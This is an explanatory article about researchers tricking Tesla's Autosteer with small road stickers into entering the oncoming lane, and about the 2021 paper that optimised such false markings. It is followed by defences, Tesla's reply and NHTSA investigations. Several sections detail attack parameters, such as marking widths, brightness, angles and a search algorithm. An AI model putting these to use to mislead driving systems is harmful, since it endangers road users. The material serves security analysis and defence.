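On an ordinary stretch of road, the stickers would have had to compete with the painted lines on either side of the car, which the lane-hiding test had just shown the software detected reliably. To reach the oncoming lane, the car would also have had to cross the centre line within its camera's view. Intersections often have no such lines. Jing and colleagues chose a crossroads because the lines of the straight lane disappear in front of the car there. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World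 Adversarial Attacks* likewise describes an attack on a Model S that uses several small stickers where the road has no original lane line.

The gap is also short. The stickers had to guide the car only until it could follow the real lines on the far side, so a few could be enough.

A false line is also harder to recognise by its shape at an intersection, because road authorities sometimes paint short dashes there to guide drivers across, particularly where lanes turn or shift sideways. Software that rejected every row of small marks in an intersection would reject some real markings. To tell real marks from false ones, it would have to check where they led, and the lab criticised Autopilot for not doing this.

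The lab ran its test at an intersection, which limits what the test can show about highways, where Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), which cites the lab's report, describes itself as the first systematic study of such attacks on lane-centring systems within their intended operating conditions. This implies that the lab's test had not settled whether the attacks work in those conditions. Highways also have gaps in their lines, at exits and construction sites, but the lab reported no test at such a gap. Autosteer evidently kept working at the intersection, though, so a driver who ignored the manual and used it there could have been steered off course as the test car was.

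### The number of stickers and other missing details

The lab wrote that it had pasted "some small stickers" on the road. Many accounts of the road test mention three stickers, but the lab used that number only for the squares in the digital picture. Its English announcement refers to "interference stickers" and its Chinese announcement to "interference information" placed on the road surface, both without a number. The part of the video's description quoted in InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* gives neither a number nor a colour.

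InsideEVs and Schrader (2019), in *You Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*, nevertheless reported three stickers on the road, and Futurism reported three white stickers in a row. The number may have come from the digital test. It could still be correct for the road, but nothing the lab wrote supports it. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* more safely described "a series of small stickers".

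The evidence for the colour is better. Schrader wrote that the stickers in the video were white, as did GearBrain in *Hackers trick Tesla Autopilot to swerve into opposite lane using white stickers*. White would be an obvious choice for imitating lane paint. Schrader also passed on a claim that small red stickers had worked. The lab describes no such test, but it used red dashes to represent the stickers in its diagram and red circles to mark them in its photograph. A quick reader could easily mistake these annotations for the stickers.

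The lab did not report the size, shape or spacing of the stickers either. It wrote that the materials were easy to obtain, and Tesla mentioned tape in its reply to the lab. The lab did not give the car's speed. According to the owner's manual, a driver with no car ahead had to be going at least 30 km/h to switch Autosteer on, so the car was probably moving at least that fast on the approach. GearBrain called the test a "closed-road demonstration", but the lab did not say whether it had closed the road. It also did not say whether Autopilot gave any warning or how far the car travelled in the oncoming lane before someone took over.

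The lab's most serious omission is the number of test runs. One successful drive is enough to prove that stickers can mislead the car, which is what the lab claimed, but it does not show how often they would. The lab called the attack "simple to deploy", and laying a few stickers is simple. But the lab did not report how long it took to find an arrangement that worked, or whether the same arrangement would work at another intersection or in different light.

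The lab also did not mention driving through the same intersection without stickers. Autosteer had no lane lines to follow there, so the car might have wandered on its own. Coincidence is not very plausible, since the team had planned to send the car into the oncoming lane and it went there. The digital test also makes it likely that the car detected the stickers as a line. But a few runs without stickers would have shown how close the car came to the oncoming lane on its own, and so how much of the swerve the stickers caused.

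### Was it an adversarial example?

The lab defined adversarial examples as inputs to a neural network that can result in incorrect output. The stickers fit this definition, but so does any ordinary photograph that a network gets wrong. MIT Technology Review, which called the sticker test an "adversarial attack", used a narrower definition that required a specially crafted input. The stickers meet that condition too, at least in the sense that the team placed them to mislead the car.

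The term fits less well if it implies that an algorithm designed the pattern. An algorithm chose the noise on the panda, the texture that set off the wipers and the changes to the real lane line. For the fake lane, the lab wrote only that it had painted squares in a picture and pasted stickers on the ground. It did not mention optimising the arrangement.

Tencent Keen Security Lab was inconsistent about whether it used an algorithm to place the stickers. In its abstract, it said it used an improved optimisation algorithm to generate adversarial examples for both the wipers and lane recognition, though the lane recognition part could refer only to the lane-hiding test. It also listed a "design weakness" of lane recognition in Autosteer mode as an additional finding. In its list of achievements, it attributed the disturbance of the wipers to adversarial examples, but the drive into the oncoming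 lane to "minor changes on the road". It made the same distinction in both announcements. The team may have used an algorithm to place the stickers, but it never showed that it had.

Others have classified the attack differently. The security expert Bruce Schneier used the broad term "adversarial machine learning" in his title, and judged the stickers in the lab's photograph "unobtrusive" (Schneier (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 159* refers to "crafted adversarial samples". *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* calls an optimised pattern of dirt on the road an adversarial example, but classes small stickers as a "drawing-lane-line attack". The paper rates drawing a line as the less effective method but the more severe weakness, because it is so easy to do. The dirt pattern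 requires full knowledge of the network and a lot of work on the road.

A false lane line can be an adversarial example even in the strict sense. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by varying and combining the best ones, to shape the gaps in a shadow so that lane detectors identified the bright patches as paint. The shadows made a real car leave its lane while it was steered by a Comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that owners can add to their cars. In a separate study, 83.6% of participants failed to detect the patterns. Keen Lab described its own marks as inconspicuous but did not measure how often people detected them.

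It matters more whether a human driver would have made the same mistake. A driver who noticed a few small stickers would most likely have ignored them and steered for the correct lane on the far side. This difference between what a person and a network make of the same scene is central to the idea of an adversarial example, and the stickers appear to have exploited it. If they had looked like a lane line to people as well, they would have been closer to a forged road marking than to the panda picture. Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, took roughly this view in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, calling the altered road "more akin to a booby trap" than a bug. The term "adversarial example" is still reasonable, provided nobody takes it to mean that the lab had calculated where to put the stickers.

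If the stickers needed no calculation, an attacker would need less skill than the rest of the lab's work suggests, and old tape or patches of repaired asphalt might occasionally have the same effect by accident. The lab did not test these marks. Jing and colleagues, five of whom were affiliated with Keen Lab, later wrote that placing stickers by trial and error was laborious and error-prone, and built a system to search for good positions automatically. Their experience suggests that stray marks would seldom fall in the right place.

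## Measurements on the same model in the 2021 paper

Keen Lab's 2019 account of the stickers contains almost no numbers. Jing and colleagues presented many of the missing numbers in August 2021 at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic computer security conference. They measured how strongly Autopilot detected different false markings, used an algorithm to search for better ones, and then drove a Model S across an intersection with markings on the ground.

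### How the two publications are related

The car model, Autopilot hardware and software version were the same as in 2019. Two of the paper's five Keen Lab researchers, Sen Nie and Yuefeng Du, had also co-written *Free-Fall*, the account of the lab's 2016 attack.

None of the 49 references in the 2021 paper, however, is to the lab's 2019 report on its lane tests. Jing and colleagues call their work "the first investigation" of lane detection in a real vehicle. The only earlier demonstration on a Tesla that they mention is by Ben Nassi and colleagues, who projected images onto the road. Jing and colleagues object that this works only in the dark and that a driver would easily notice it. *Dirty Road Can Attack*, a paper at the same conference, more accurately describes Tencent's 2019 work as the only earlier study of adversarial attacks on a lane-centring system in production. Perhaps the Keen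 Lab researchers still called their paper the first because they thought of it as the full academic version of the same project, but that wouldn't explain why they left out the reference.

The two road tests are also very similar. In both, the car takes the real centre line for its right-hand line and ends up in the oncoming lane. Neither publication gives a date or a place, so these could be two drives or one drive described twice. The 2021 team generated its markings with a search algorithm, while the 2019 report mentions no calculation for the stickers, which suggests two drives. But the 2019 description is so short that it could have left the calculation out. The software version doesn't help date the later test, because the lab had a good reason to keep a car on the old release, where it still had root privilege.

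The 2021 test should not count as an independent replication, which would require a different team to get the same result with its own car. Keen Lab either got the result in two drives with the same model and software, or got it in a single drive that the 2021 paper documents better than the 2019 report did.

### Scoring a false marking

An algorithm needs a number to improve when it searches for a good marking. An attacker wants a marking that the software detects clearly and the driver overlooks, so the researchers measured both.

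They called the first measure the visibility of the lane. It is the sum of the grey values of all the lane pixels in the lane map. The second measure is the visibility of the marking. For this they took every camera pixel that the marking covered and added up how much brighter the marking made it, on a scale from 0 to 255. The overall score is the ratio of the two:

S = lane visibility / marking visibility

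If no false line appears, S is zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a marking covers 20 pixels of the camera picture and makes each one 10 steps brighter. Its visibility is 20 × 10 = 200. In the lane map, 400 pixels each have a grey value of 200, so the lane visibility is 400 × 200 = 80,000. Dividing this by the marking's visibility gives a score of 80,000 / 200 = 400. If the marking brightened each pixel by 20 steps instead of 10 and the lane map stayed the same, the score would drop to 200.

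S is a ratio with no upper limit, not a probability, and there is no known score above which the car starts to steer. A weak false line can score higher than a strong one if the marking that caused it is small enough. For example, the researchers began one experiment with a marking 20 centimetres wide and 3 metres long, which scored 23.88. Narrowing it to 1 centimetre raised the score to 74.82 but cut the marking's area to a twentieth. If its visibility shrank in proportion to its area, the false line lost more than four-fifths of its strength while the score tripled.

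Marking visibility is also a crude substitute for what a driver would notice. It accounts for area and brightness, but not for shape, road texture or where the driver is looking. Jing and colleagues describe their best markings as nearly invisible, but this is their own judgement, since they report no test with drivers. *Dirty Road Can Attack* does include a user study of how noticeable its road patches were.

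### Searching for a better one

Eight numbers described each marking or row of markings: length, width, distance ahead of the car, distance to the side, added brightness, angle, the number of marks and the gap between them. The researchers set the angle by hand because it depends on where an attacker wants the car to go. They also set the number of marks by hand because it has to be a whole number, which makes the search harder. An algorithm searched for the best values of the other six.

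The team compared five algorithms, and all of them found markings that worked. Particle swarm optimisation found the highest-scoring ones. Keen Lab had already used this method on the wipers, where each "particle" was a noise pattern with a value for every pixel in the picture. In the lane tests, each particle was a short list of numbers describing a marking, so there were far fewer possibilities to explore.

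The swarm had 30 particles and ran for 30 rounds. In every round the algorithm scored each particle's marking and then changed each of its numbers by an amount called the velocity:

new velocity = 0.3 × old velocity + r<sub>1</sub> × (own best − current value) + r<sub>2</sub> × (swarm's best − current value)

Both "best" values come from the highest-scoring markings so far. The factors r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are random numbers, usually between 0 and 1, that keep the particles from all taking the same route.

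Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a particle's marking is 100 centimetres long and got 10 centimetres shorter in the last round. The particle's own best marking was 90 centimetres long and the swarm's best was 60. If both random factors are 0.5, the new velocity is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−40) = −28, so the particle's next marking is 72 centimetres long. Its width, position and brightness change in the same step, so the swarm can find combinations such as a narrower marking that works only if it is also longer.

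The researchers also tried a simpler search, close to starting with a big marking and shrinking it until the software no longer detects it. From the marking that scored 23.88, they tested 10 widths and kept the best, then did the same with 251 lengths and then 1,001 distances from the car. The best score after these 1,262 evaluations was 369.09, while the swarm reached 449.70 after 87. At one second per evaluation, the minimum that Keen Lab gave for its wiper tests, the swarm would take about a minute and a half and the simpler search 21 minutes.

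The comparison is rather favourable to the swarm, though. Most of the 1,262 evaluations were used to move the marking along ten metres of road in one-centimetre steps, and ten-centimetre steps would have needed about a tenth as many. The shrinking method also kept the brightness and sideways position fixed, while the swarm seems to have been free to change them.

Chance also affects the scores. For one straight marking in the same camera picture, the paper gives a best score of 485.6 in one experiment and 579.11 in another, a wider gap than the one between the two methods. The swarm may well be the better method, but one run of each is weak evidence of how much better it is.

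Even the clumsy method found a marking that worked, which matters more for judging the danger. Getting access to the lane map was the hard part.

### Which markings the network accepted

The researchers ran the search on five pictures from the car's camera. None of the original pictures produced a lane line on the side where they wanted one. The search found a marking that worked for all five, but the highest score was more than five times the lowest.

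| Scene | Best score |
|---|---|
| Clean, bright ground with nothing else in view | 579.11 |
| Clean, dim ground in an underground garage | 562.81 |
| Clean, dark ground outdoors with other objects in view | 315.33 |
| The same outdoor place in brighter light | 177.13 |
| Dirty, bright ground at a corner with other objects in view | 107.64 |

Jing and colleagues attribute the two high scores to the clean ground, where a small marking easily stands out. This is plausible, but five pictures are too few to separate the effect of dirt from the effects of light or other objects. The paper also lists the scene that scored 177.13 as clean in one place and dirty in another.

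The best markings were long and narrow, between 1 and 5 centimetres wide and about 60 to 130 centimetres long. Painted lane lines are also long and narrow, so the network may have been responding to a familiar shape. In three of the five scenes, the best marking was only 1 centimetre wide. With the illustrative camera used in earlier sections, a strip of that width 10 metres away is one pixel wide, and the network probably received the picture at half that resolution. The markings were also faint, between 7 and 28 steps brighter than the ground on the scale of 255.

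The researchers call this over-sensitivity, and it gave the paper its title, *Too Good to Be Safe*. The tests support the term in one respect, because the network detected a lane from a faint strip 1 centimetre wide, which is very weak evidence. But the researchers only looked for markings that would trigger a lane detection. They didn't count how often ordinary cracks, seams and stains do so, which would better test whether the network is too sensitive for normal driving.

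The researchers also tested markings at angles from 0 to 30 degrees. The angle matters because a false line has to slant to lead a car out of its lane. The paper's general conclusion is that the score falls as the angle grows, but its detailed results show no drop at small angles. For markings on the left of the car, the average score was 466 when they were straight, 497 at 10 degrees, 469 at 20 degrees and 268 at 30 degrees. Scores on the right were lower at every angle, but they also rose slightly at first, from 293 for straight markings to 303 at 10 degrees. So at 10 degrees, the slant in the previous section's example, a slanted false line was no harder to create than a straight one. Using several marks instead of one made little consistent difference.

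### Stickers on the ground

All these scores come from edited pictures. To test whether real markings would have the same effect, the team put stickers on the ground and drove towards them from 15 metres away to 3 metres away, recording 60 frames of the lane map.

The stickers were white because it is hard to brighten a real road by a precise amount. A white sticker is much brighter than the faint strips the algorithm tended to select, so it is easier for both the camera and the driver to see. The scores from the edited pictures therefore don't apply to the stickers. The researchers thought a single sticker, 1 centimetre wide but 1.5 metres long, could hardly be noticed in a photograph taken from the driver's viewpoint.

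The network detected a false lane from one sticker and from two shorter ones, in both bright and dark conditions. Lighting made little difference with one sticker, but with two, the false lane was stronger in the dark when the car was at least 7 metres away.

Stickers at 15 or 30 degrees produced clearly weaker lanes than straight stickers. The 15-degree result differs from the one with edited pictures, probably because the algorithm designed a new marking for every angle in the pictures, while the team appears to have turned the same stickers for the road test.

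The approach test provides evidence that was missing in 2019. Swapping one picture for another had shown only that the network could be wrong about a single frame. A false line lasting one frame would hardly move a car, since the steering can turn only a little before the next frame arrives. With real stickers, the false lane appeared over much of the approach, even as the marking changed size and position in the picture. The paper shows one curve for each condition, apparently from one approach each, so the results may vary from drive to drive by an unknown amount. The graphs also use a different scale from the scores. They stop at 350, but two bright pixels would exceed that in a plain sum of grey values.

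### The crossroads run

The car may not turn even if a bright streak appears in the lane map, because tracking, planning and control can absorb a lot of errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks caused more than 70% of objects to go undetected, yet could fail to change the complete driving system's behavior.

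*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* demonstrated a problem specific to lane detection, using four openly available detectors. The detector that looked most robust when the researchers compared its lines with the correct ones was the easiest to mislead once its output steered a simulated car. One reason is that a car can stay in its lane when the detected lines are wrong but still parallel to the real ones. S has the same weakness as a measure of danger, because a strong false line raises it wherever that line leads.

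Jing and colleagues therefore also tested the steering. They chose a crossroads, generated markings that produced an obvious lane there, put them on the ground, switched on Autosteer and let the car drive across. They published camera pictures and lane maps from four moments of the drive:

1. The car approaches on the correct side of the road, and the software recognises the centre line as its left-hand line.
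2. Just before the crossroads, the software detects the markings as a lane line, and the car begins to swerve.
3. The car follows the false line to the left. The centre line now appears in the lane map as the right-hand line.
4. The car is in the oncoming lane and keeps driving there.

The researchers report that nobody touched the controls during this sequence. They give the average speed as above 40 km/h in one passage of the paper and around 40 km/h in another, where they argue that a driver would have had too little time to react. Tesla confirmed to them that the attack could change the car's behaviour in Autosteer mode.

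The lane maps are the most useful addition to the 2019 account, which had no maps showing the centre line changing sides. The new maps don't show what the controller did with the lines, but the swerve is hard to explain without them.

By the end the car was 5.1 metres off course, more than two and a half times its own width. Moving from the middle of one 3.5-metre lane to the middle of the next takes only 3.5 metres, so either the lanes were wider, something separated the two directions, or the car drifted towards the far side of the oncoming lane. The paper doesn't explain how the team measured the distance. It also omits the size and number of the markings at the crossroads, the width of the crossroads, and whether the car gave any warning.

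### How often would the car have followed?

The paper describes one crossing but doesn't give a success rate for steering, the number of attempts, or whether any failed. This is the most important gap in the paper, as it was in the 2019 report.

One success is weak evidence of a high success rate, because a marking that worked on only one drive in ten would still work on the first attempt one time in ten. The evidence is weaker still if the team made several attempts and filmed the best. Ten successes in ten attempts would be much stronger evidence, since a marking that worked half the time would produce that result in fewer than one in a thousand series of ten.

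*Dirty Road Can Attack* also reports success rates, though not for a Tesla. Its road patches succeeded against OpenPilot, a lane-centring system, in at least 97.5% of 80 simulated scenarios based on recordings of real drives. In ten trials with a real car, the car hit a dummy obstacle every time. For those trials, the researchers fed a recorded attack into the car's system instead of putting a patch on the road, so they tested the car's reaction but not the camera's view of the patch.

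*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* provides the closest comparison because it adapts the 2021 paper's method of drawing false lines. The researchers had to replace the score S, which works only for networks that classify every pixel. In 40 simulated highway scenarios, they counted an attack as successful if it pushed the car at least 0.735 metres towards the intended side within 2.5 seconds. The false lines succeeded in 30% to 90% of the scenarios, depending on the detector. The rate was 58% for the one detector that classifies every pixel, as Tesla's did.

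The 58% figure is not an estimate for the Model S, because the network, controller and roads were all different. But the spread between detectors shows that one can infer little about an attack's success rate from the fact that it worked.

In the same simulations, even without an attack, the car strayed at least 0.735 metres from the human driver's path in 5% to 30% of the scenarios, partly because the simulation was imperfect. The researchers could allow for this by comparing each attacked drive with the same drive without the attack. Neither Jing and colleagues nor Keen Lab in 2019 reports a drive without markings.

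## Why the car accepted an oncoming lane

After the software recognised the stickers as a line, it could still have rejected that line because it led to the wrong side of the road. Keen Lab tried to explain why it did not.

### Did the car steer by lane vision alone?

According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, the car accepted the oncoming lane because it based its driving decisions only on the lanes that its vision software recognised, and it could not recognise which lanes were for oncoming traffic. If the car had been able to detect where the fake lane was pointing, the lab argued, it should have ignored the lane. The lab considered this ability necessary for autonomous driving on "non-closed roads", presumably ordinary roads rather than motorways.

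The evidence does not fully support the claim about lane vision. Besides the parameter checks and lane history described earlier, the software tracked other cars and objects, and the Autopilot computer also received radar data. Most of the controller's code dealt with choosing a strategy. So the controller had information besides lane lines, and because the lab had not analysed the controller, it could not know how that information was used.

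The lab observed a car following a fake lane, and several designs would produce that behaviour. The controller may have ignored everything except the lanes. Or it may have checked for oncoming vehicles and continued because the road was empty. It may even have compared the new line with its lane history and accepted it because the line began where the old one stopped and bent only gently. The parameter checks evidently accepted the fake lane, but they may not have been designed to detect one. For example, a rule that lanes must be between 2 and 5 metres wide would accept any fake lane of normal width.

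The lab did not report logging what reached the controller during the drive, though its root privilege would have allowed it to. Nor did it report repeating the drive with a dummy car standing in the oncoming lane. If the Tesla had still steered towards the dummy car, the claim would be much stronger.

Two years later, Jing and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the car is vulnerable to their attack if its steering relies only on lane detection. They mostly blamed the over-sensitive network instead. The two diagnoses are compatible because the attack needed both a network that accepted the markings and a controller that accepted the resulting lane, so fixing either could have stopped it.

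The claim that the car could not recognise an oncoming lane has better support. In the 2021 crossing, the car kept driving in the oncoming lane after passing the markings. If the software could detect a lane's direction on an empty road, it should have done so there.

A simple check for an oncoming lane could use line colour. In China and the United States, the line between opposing directions is normally yellow, so where traffic keeps right, a yellow line on the car's right suggests that the car is on the wrong side. This check would have helped only if the centre line at the test site was yellow and the software could tell line colours apart.

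The car could also have used its memory to detect that the centre line had moved from its left to its right, which cannot happen unless the car crosses the line. At some junctions the road doesn't line up exactly on both sides, so the software would have to tolerate an offset of perhaps a metre, but the fake lane shifted the car by a whole lane.

Tesla may have left out such a test because it designed Autosteer for highways. Most highways have a median or barrier between the two directions, so a car following its lane seldom has to work out which way the next lane runs. But drivers could also turn on Autosteer on other roads, where the omission mattered.

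### Proposed defences and their costs

Jing and colleagues proposed changes to both the lane detector and the controller, but did not test any of them.

The most direct defence is to reject lines that look abnormal, because a marking that drivers overlook will be much smaller than a real line. The best markings in the paper's search were 1 to 5 centimetres wide, while a painted lane line is typically 10 to 15.

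A minimum width is hard to enforce because real lines and thin strips look much the same far ahead of the car. With the illustrative camera from earlier sections, a 15-centimetre line is 15 pixels wide at 10 metres but fewer than 4 at 40 metres, and the network probably received the picture at half that resolution. The software could wait until the marking was closer, but at 40 km/h a car covers 10 metres in 0.9 seconds, which leaves little time to respond.

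A stricter filter would also reject some worn but real lines. Suppose it catches 99% of malicious markings and wrongly rejects only 1% of worn lines. If Teslas pass 100,000 worn lines for every malicious marking, the filter rejects about 1,000 real lines for each fake one it catches. These numbers are invented, but malicious markings are surely very rare, so even a small error rate on real lines would matter. A car that often loses lines will either steer worse or keep handing control back to its driver.

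An attacker could get past the filter with a wider sticker. The filter would still help, because drivers are more likely to notice a sticker as wide as a lane line.

The paper also suggests rejecting lines that are inconsistent with the real ones, such as by turning sharply. This might not have worked at Keen Lab's intersection, where the fake line may have slanted only gently and had no painted lines beside it. Checking where the line led would have been more useful than checking its angle.

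Another option is to train the network on pictures that contain such markings, so that it learns not to treat them as lanes. Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested the same for adversarial examples in general. This removes the need to choose a minimum width by hand, but the trade-off between rejecting fake lines and detecting worn ones remains. The network may also learn to reject the markings in its training pictures but still accept a new kind.

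Keen Lab recommends that the controller use more than the detected lanes as evidence. Cameras or radar can detect an approaching car, which is a strong reason not to enter its lane. On an empty road they would detect no cars, so the Tesla could still enter the oncoming lane and meet traffic later.

GPS doesn't depend on traffic, but it is often wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane. The car's direction of travel would not reveal the mistake, since a northbound car in the southbound lane is still heading north. GPS would help only with a more precise receiver and a map of which way each lane runs. The authors also mention lidar, which measures distances with laser light and could locate kerbs and barriers, but the lab did not list it among Autopilot's sensors.

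Finally, they propose that the car should warn the driver about an abnormal line, turn off Autosteer and require the driver to take over. A mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken turn, but if worn paint sets off the warning every few kilometres, drivers will learn to ignore it.

### What Tesla changed

Tesla has since replaced most of the lane recognition that the stickers fooled, mainly so that its cars could drive on city streets. The much larger network in the version 9 files from autumn 2018 was an early sign of this change.

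At Tesla's AI Day in August 2021, Andrej Karpathy said the company had stopped detecting lanes separately in each camera's picture because lines that looked accurate there could be badly misplaced once the software projected them onto the road. The new network combined the pictures from eight cameras and predicted the layout of the road directly, as if seen from above. It also had a memory, part of which updated with distance travelled instead of time, so the lane markings a car had passed on its way to a junction would stay in memory while it waited there. A memory like this might have helped at Keen Lab's intersection.

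Tesla described a further change at its next AI Day, in September 2022. Its engineers said early Autopilot had recognised only a few lane arrangements, such as the car's own lane and its neighbours, which was good enough for highways but not for turns at intersections. The newer network predicted lanes as a series of connected points, including where they forked, merged or continued across an intersection. It also used a map with basic information such as the number of lanes.

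This comes fairly close to what Keen Lab had asked for. A network that predicts which lane continues into which must learn something about the direction of traffic, and stickers on a road do not change the map. But in 2021 Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar, one of the sensors that Jing and colleagues wanted the controller to use.

In early 2024, version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, replaced most of the hand-written code for city driving with a single neural network trained on video. Tesla now sells the system as FSD (Supervised), and it is still Level 2. Outsiders can no longer assume that the car steers by a list of detected lines. Stickers might no longer work in the way Keen Lab described, but they might still influence a network that learned to drive from camera images, and it would be harder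 to find out why.

The presentations were mostly about FSD and did not show how much of the new design reached ordinary Autopilot. Keen Lab's own car would have needed a newer computer to run the later versions of FSD. In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer with new cars in the United States and Canada. Those cars came with cruise control, and buyers who also wanted automatic steering had to pay for FSD (Supervised). Cars already on the road kept Autopilot.

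A newer Tesla would probably do better at the same intersection because it has more cameras, a memory and a map, but this is a prediction from the design. Jing and colleagues planned to check in future work whether Autopilot would adopt a countermeasure. Neither their paper nor the 2019 report includes a test on newer software that could check the prediction.

### Teslas in oncoming lanes without an attacker

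Newer Teslas have reportedly entered oncoming lanes with no attacker involved. On 7 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD) that covers about 2.88 million cars. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 reports, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the reports concern cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes.

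The evidence on opposing lanes consisted of 18 complaints, two media reports and two of the crash reports that manufacturers must file when driver assistance was on. Some of the cars entered an opposing lane during or after a turn. Others crossed a double yellow line while going straight, or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road despite signs. Most of this evidence is what people told the regulator, and some complaints describe more than one kind of error. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how far the cars had driven with FSD on.

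As in Keen Lab's test, a Tesla with driver assistance on ends up on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA found that the violations seemed to happen most often at intersections. The cause is probably different, since NHTSA does not mention tampering with the road in any of its cases.

Unlike Autosteer, FSD also turns at junctions and chooses lanes, so it can choose the wrong lane even when it has recognised every line correctly. A car that crosses a double yellow line may have failed to detect the line, which is the opposite of detecting one that isn't there. It may also have detected the line and planned a path across it anyway, or relied on an incorrect map.

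Some errors seem to depend on location. Several red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there. An unusual road layout could also repeatedly lead cars into an oncoming lane, as stickers might, without anyone intending it. But NHTSA described no such cluster of opposing-lane incidents.

The complaints are therefore not evidence that a current Tesla would follow stickers. If they are accurate, though, they show that Tesla's newer software does not reliably keep cars out of oncoming lanes, whatever checks it now contains.

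The regulator has asked for data that could separate the possible causes. In a letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it told Tesla to provide a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include how the system classified the lane markings, whether it was right, whether the result conflicted with the map, and what path the system planned. The letter also asked how many miles the cars had travelled with FSD on. By then the agency had 80 reports. (Electrek (2026) called this a 60% increase, but from 58 it is 38%.)

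Tesla was supposed to answer by 19 January 2026 but repeatedly asked for more time. In January the company still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day (NHTSA, 2026). Tesla explained that its keyword search had also found many unrelated items, so this is not a count of violations. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 4 March, gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its own tests and its changes to the software. On 20 March NHTSA granted another partial extension. News coverage up to November 2026 gave no sign that the agency had closed the investigation or moved it to the next stage, an engineering analysis.

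A different investigation of FSD reached that stage in March 2026, but it concerns how the system performs in poor visibility, not cars entering the wrong lane. NHTSA counted nine crashes in that investigation, one of them fatal.

A Tesla's crash in oncoming lanes may have little to do with lane recognition. On 22 August 2026, a 2021 Model Y ran off the left side of Route 55 in New Jersey, crossed the grass median, hit a tree and struck an oncoming SUV, killing the SUV's driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median and killed a man* that Tesla's filing with NHTSA marked the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The headline does not specify whether Autopilot or FSD was on. Manufacturers must report a fatal crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, so the filing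 alone does not establish whether the driver or the software was steering when the car left the road. The car was also probably not following a lane, real or fake, as it crossed the grass median.

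## Tesla's response and whether a driver could intervene in time

Tesla did not dispute that the stickers had led the car into the oncoming lane. It replied that the researchers had altered the road, and that the result was no cause for concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to do so.

### What Tesla told the lab and reporters

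Tencent Keen Security Lab's announcement included a separate reply from Tesla to each finding. In the reply about lanes, Tesla called the demonstration "not a real-world concern". Reporters received a single statement that covered both the lanes and the wipers and used the phrase "not a realistic concern". CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* and The Register's *FYI* (2019) both quoted it.

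Tesla's use of "realistic" is easier to defend. "Real-world" makes sense only if Tesla meant that ordinary drivers would never come across such stickers, because the lab had stuck real stickers to the ground in front of a real car. Tesla probably did mean this, since it wrote of the wiper test that drivers would not face a television directly in front of the windscreen. It also denied that the wiper test had revealed a safety or security issue, but made no such denial about the lane test. It added that the automatic wiper setting was in beta and that drivers could choose the manual one.

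Both versions mix up how likely the attack is with how much harm it would do. A driver's ability to take over may limit the harm, but it doesn't affect whether anyone will put stickers on a road. Tesla gave evidence about likelihood only in its reply about the gamepad, where it wrote that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the report.

This is weak evidence about the stickers. A driver who corrected a swerve at an intersection would have little reason to suspect tampering, and Tesla might not have learned even of a crash. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla largely received crash data from its cars only when an airbag or a similar explosive-driven safety device had gone off. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

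Tesla also refused the lab a bug bounty, a reward that companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws. Tesla had started its bounty programme in 2014, and FreightWaves put the maximum award at $15,000. In a statement quoted in full in Packet Storm's *Researchers Trick Tesla Autopilot Into Steering Into Oncoming Traffic*, Tesla wrote that the report was not eligible but gave no reason. Tesla had already fixed the flaws that allowed the break-in by the time the lab reported this research, so that part may have been ineligible. The lane and wiper tests may have been out of scope because, as Packet Storm noted, people generally did not count changes to the physical environment as attacks on self-driving systems.

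Bug bounties suit flaws that an engineer can find in the code and repair. Two researchers had received $35,000 a month earlier for hacking a Tesla's web browser, according to CyberScoop. Repairing a browser is a much better-defined task than teaching a neural network which pale marks to ignore.

The refusal was friendly, and in the same sentence Tesla acknowledged the "extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill" behind the report and said it looked forward to the group's next one. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted on 1 April 2019, "Solid work by Keen, as usual". He did not mention the stickers, so we can't tell from the tweet whether he took them more seriously than his company did.

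### What the updates fixed

Tesla told reporters that it had fixed the report's "primary vulnerability" with security updates in 2017 and 2018, before Tencent Keen Security Lab reported the research. Tesla was referring to the break-in that had let the lab steer the car with a gamepad. In the replies that the lab printed, Tesla mentioned the updates only in its answer about the gamepad, and it never claimed to have fixed the lane recognition.

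Some press coverage was unclear about which flaws Tesla had fixed. CyberScoop attributed both the remote steering and the drive into the wrong lane to a vulnerability in Tesla's firmware, then reported that Tesla had fixed the "primary" flaw. Readers could reasonably have concluded that the stickers no longer worked. The Register first wrote that Tesla had "seemingly patched the security bugs", but said further down that it was unclear whether the company had fully fixed the lane and wiper flaws. MIT Technology Review correctly reported that the fix covered only the steering hack.

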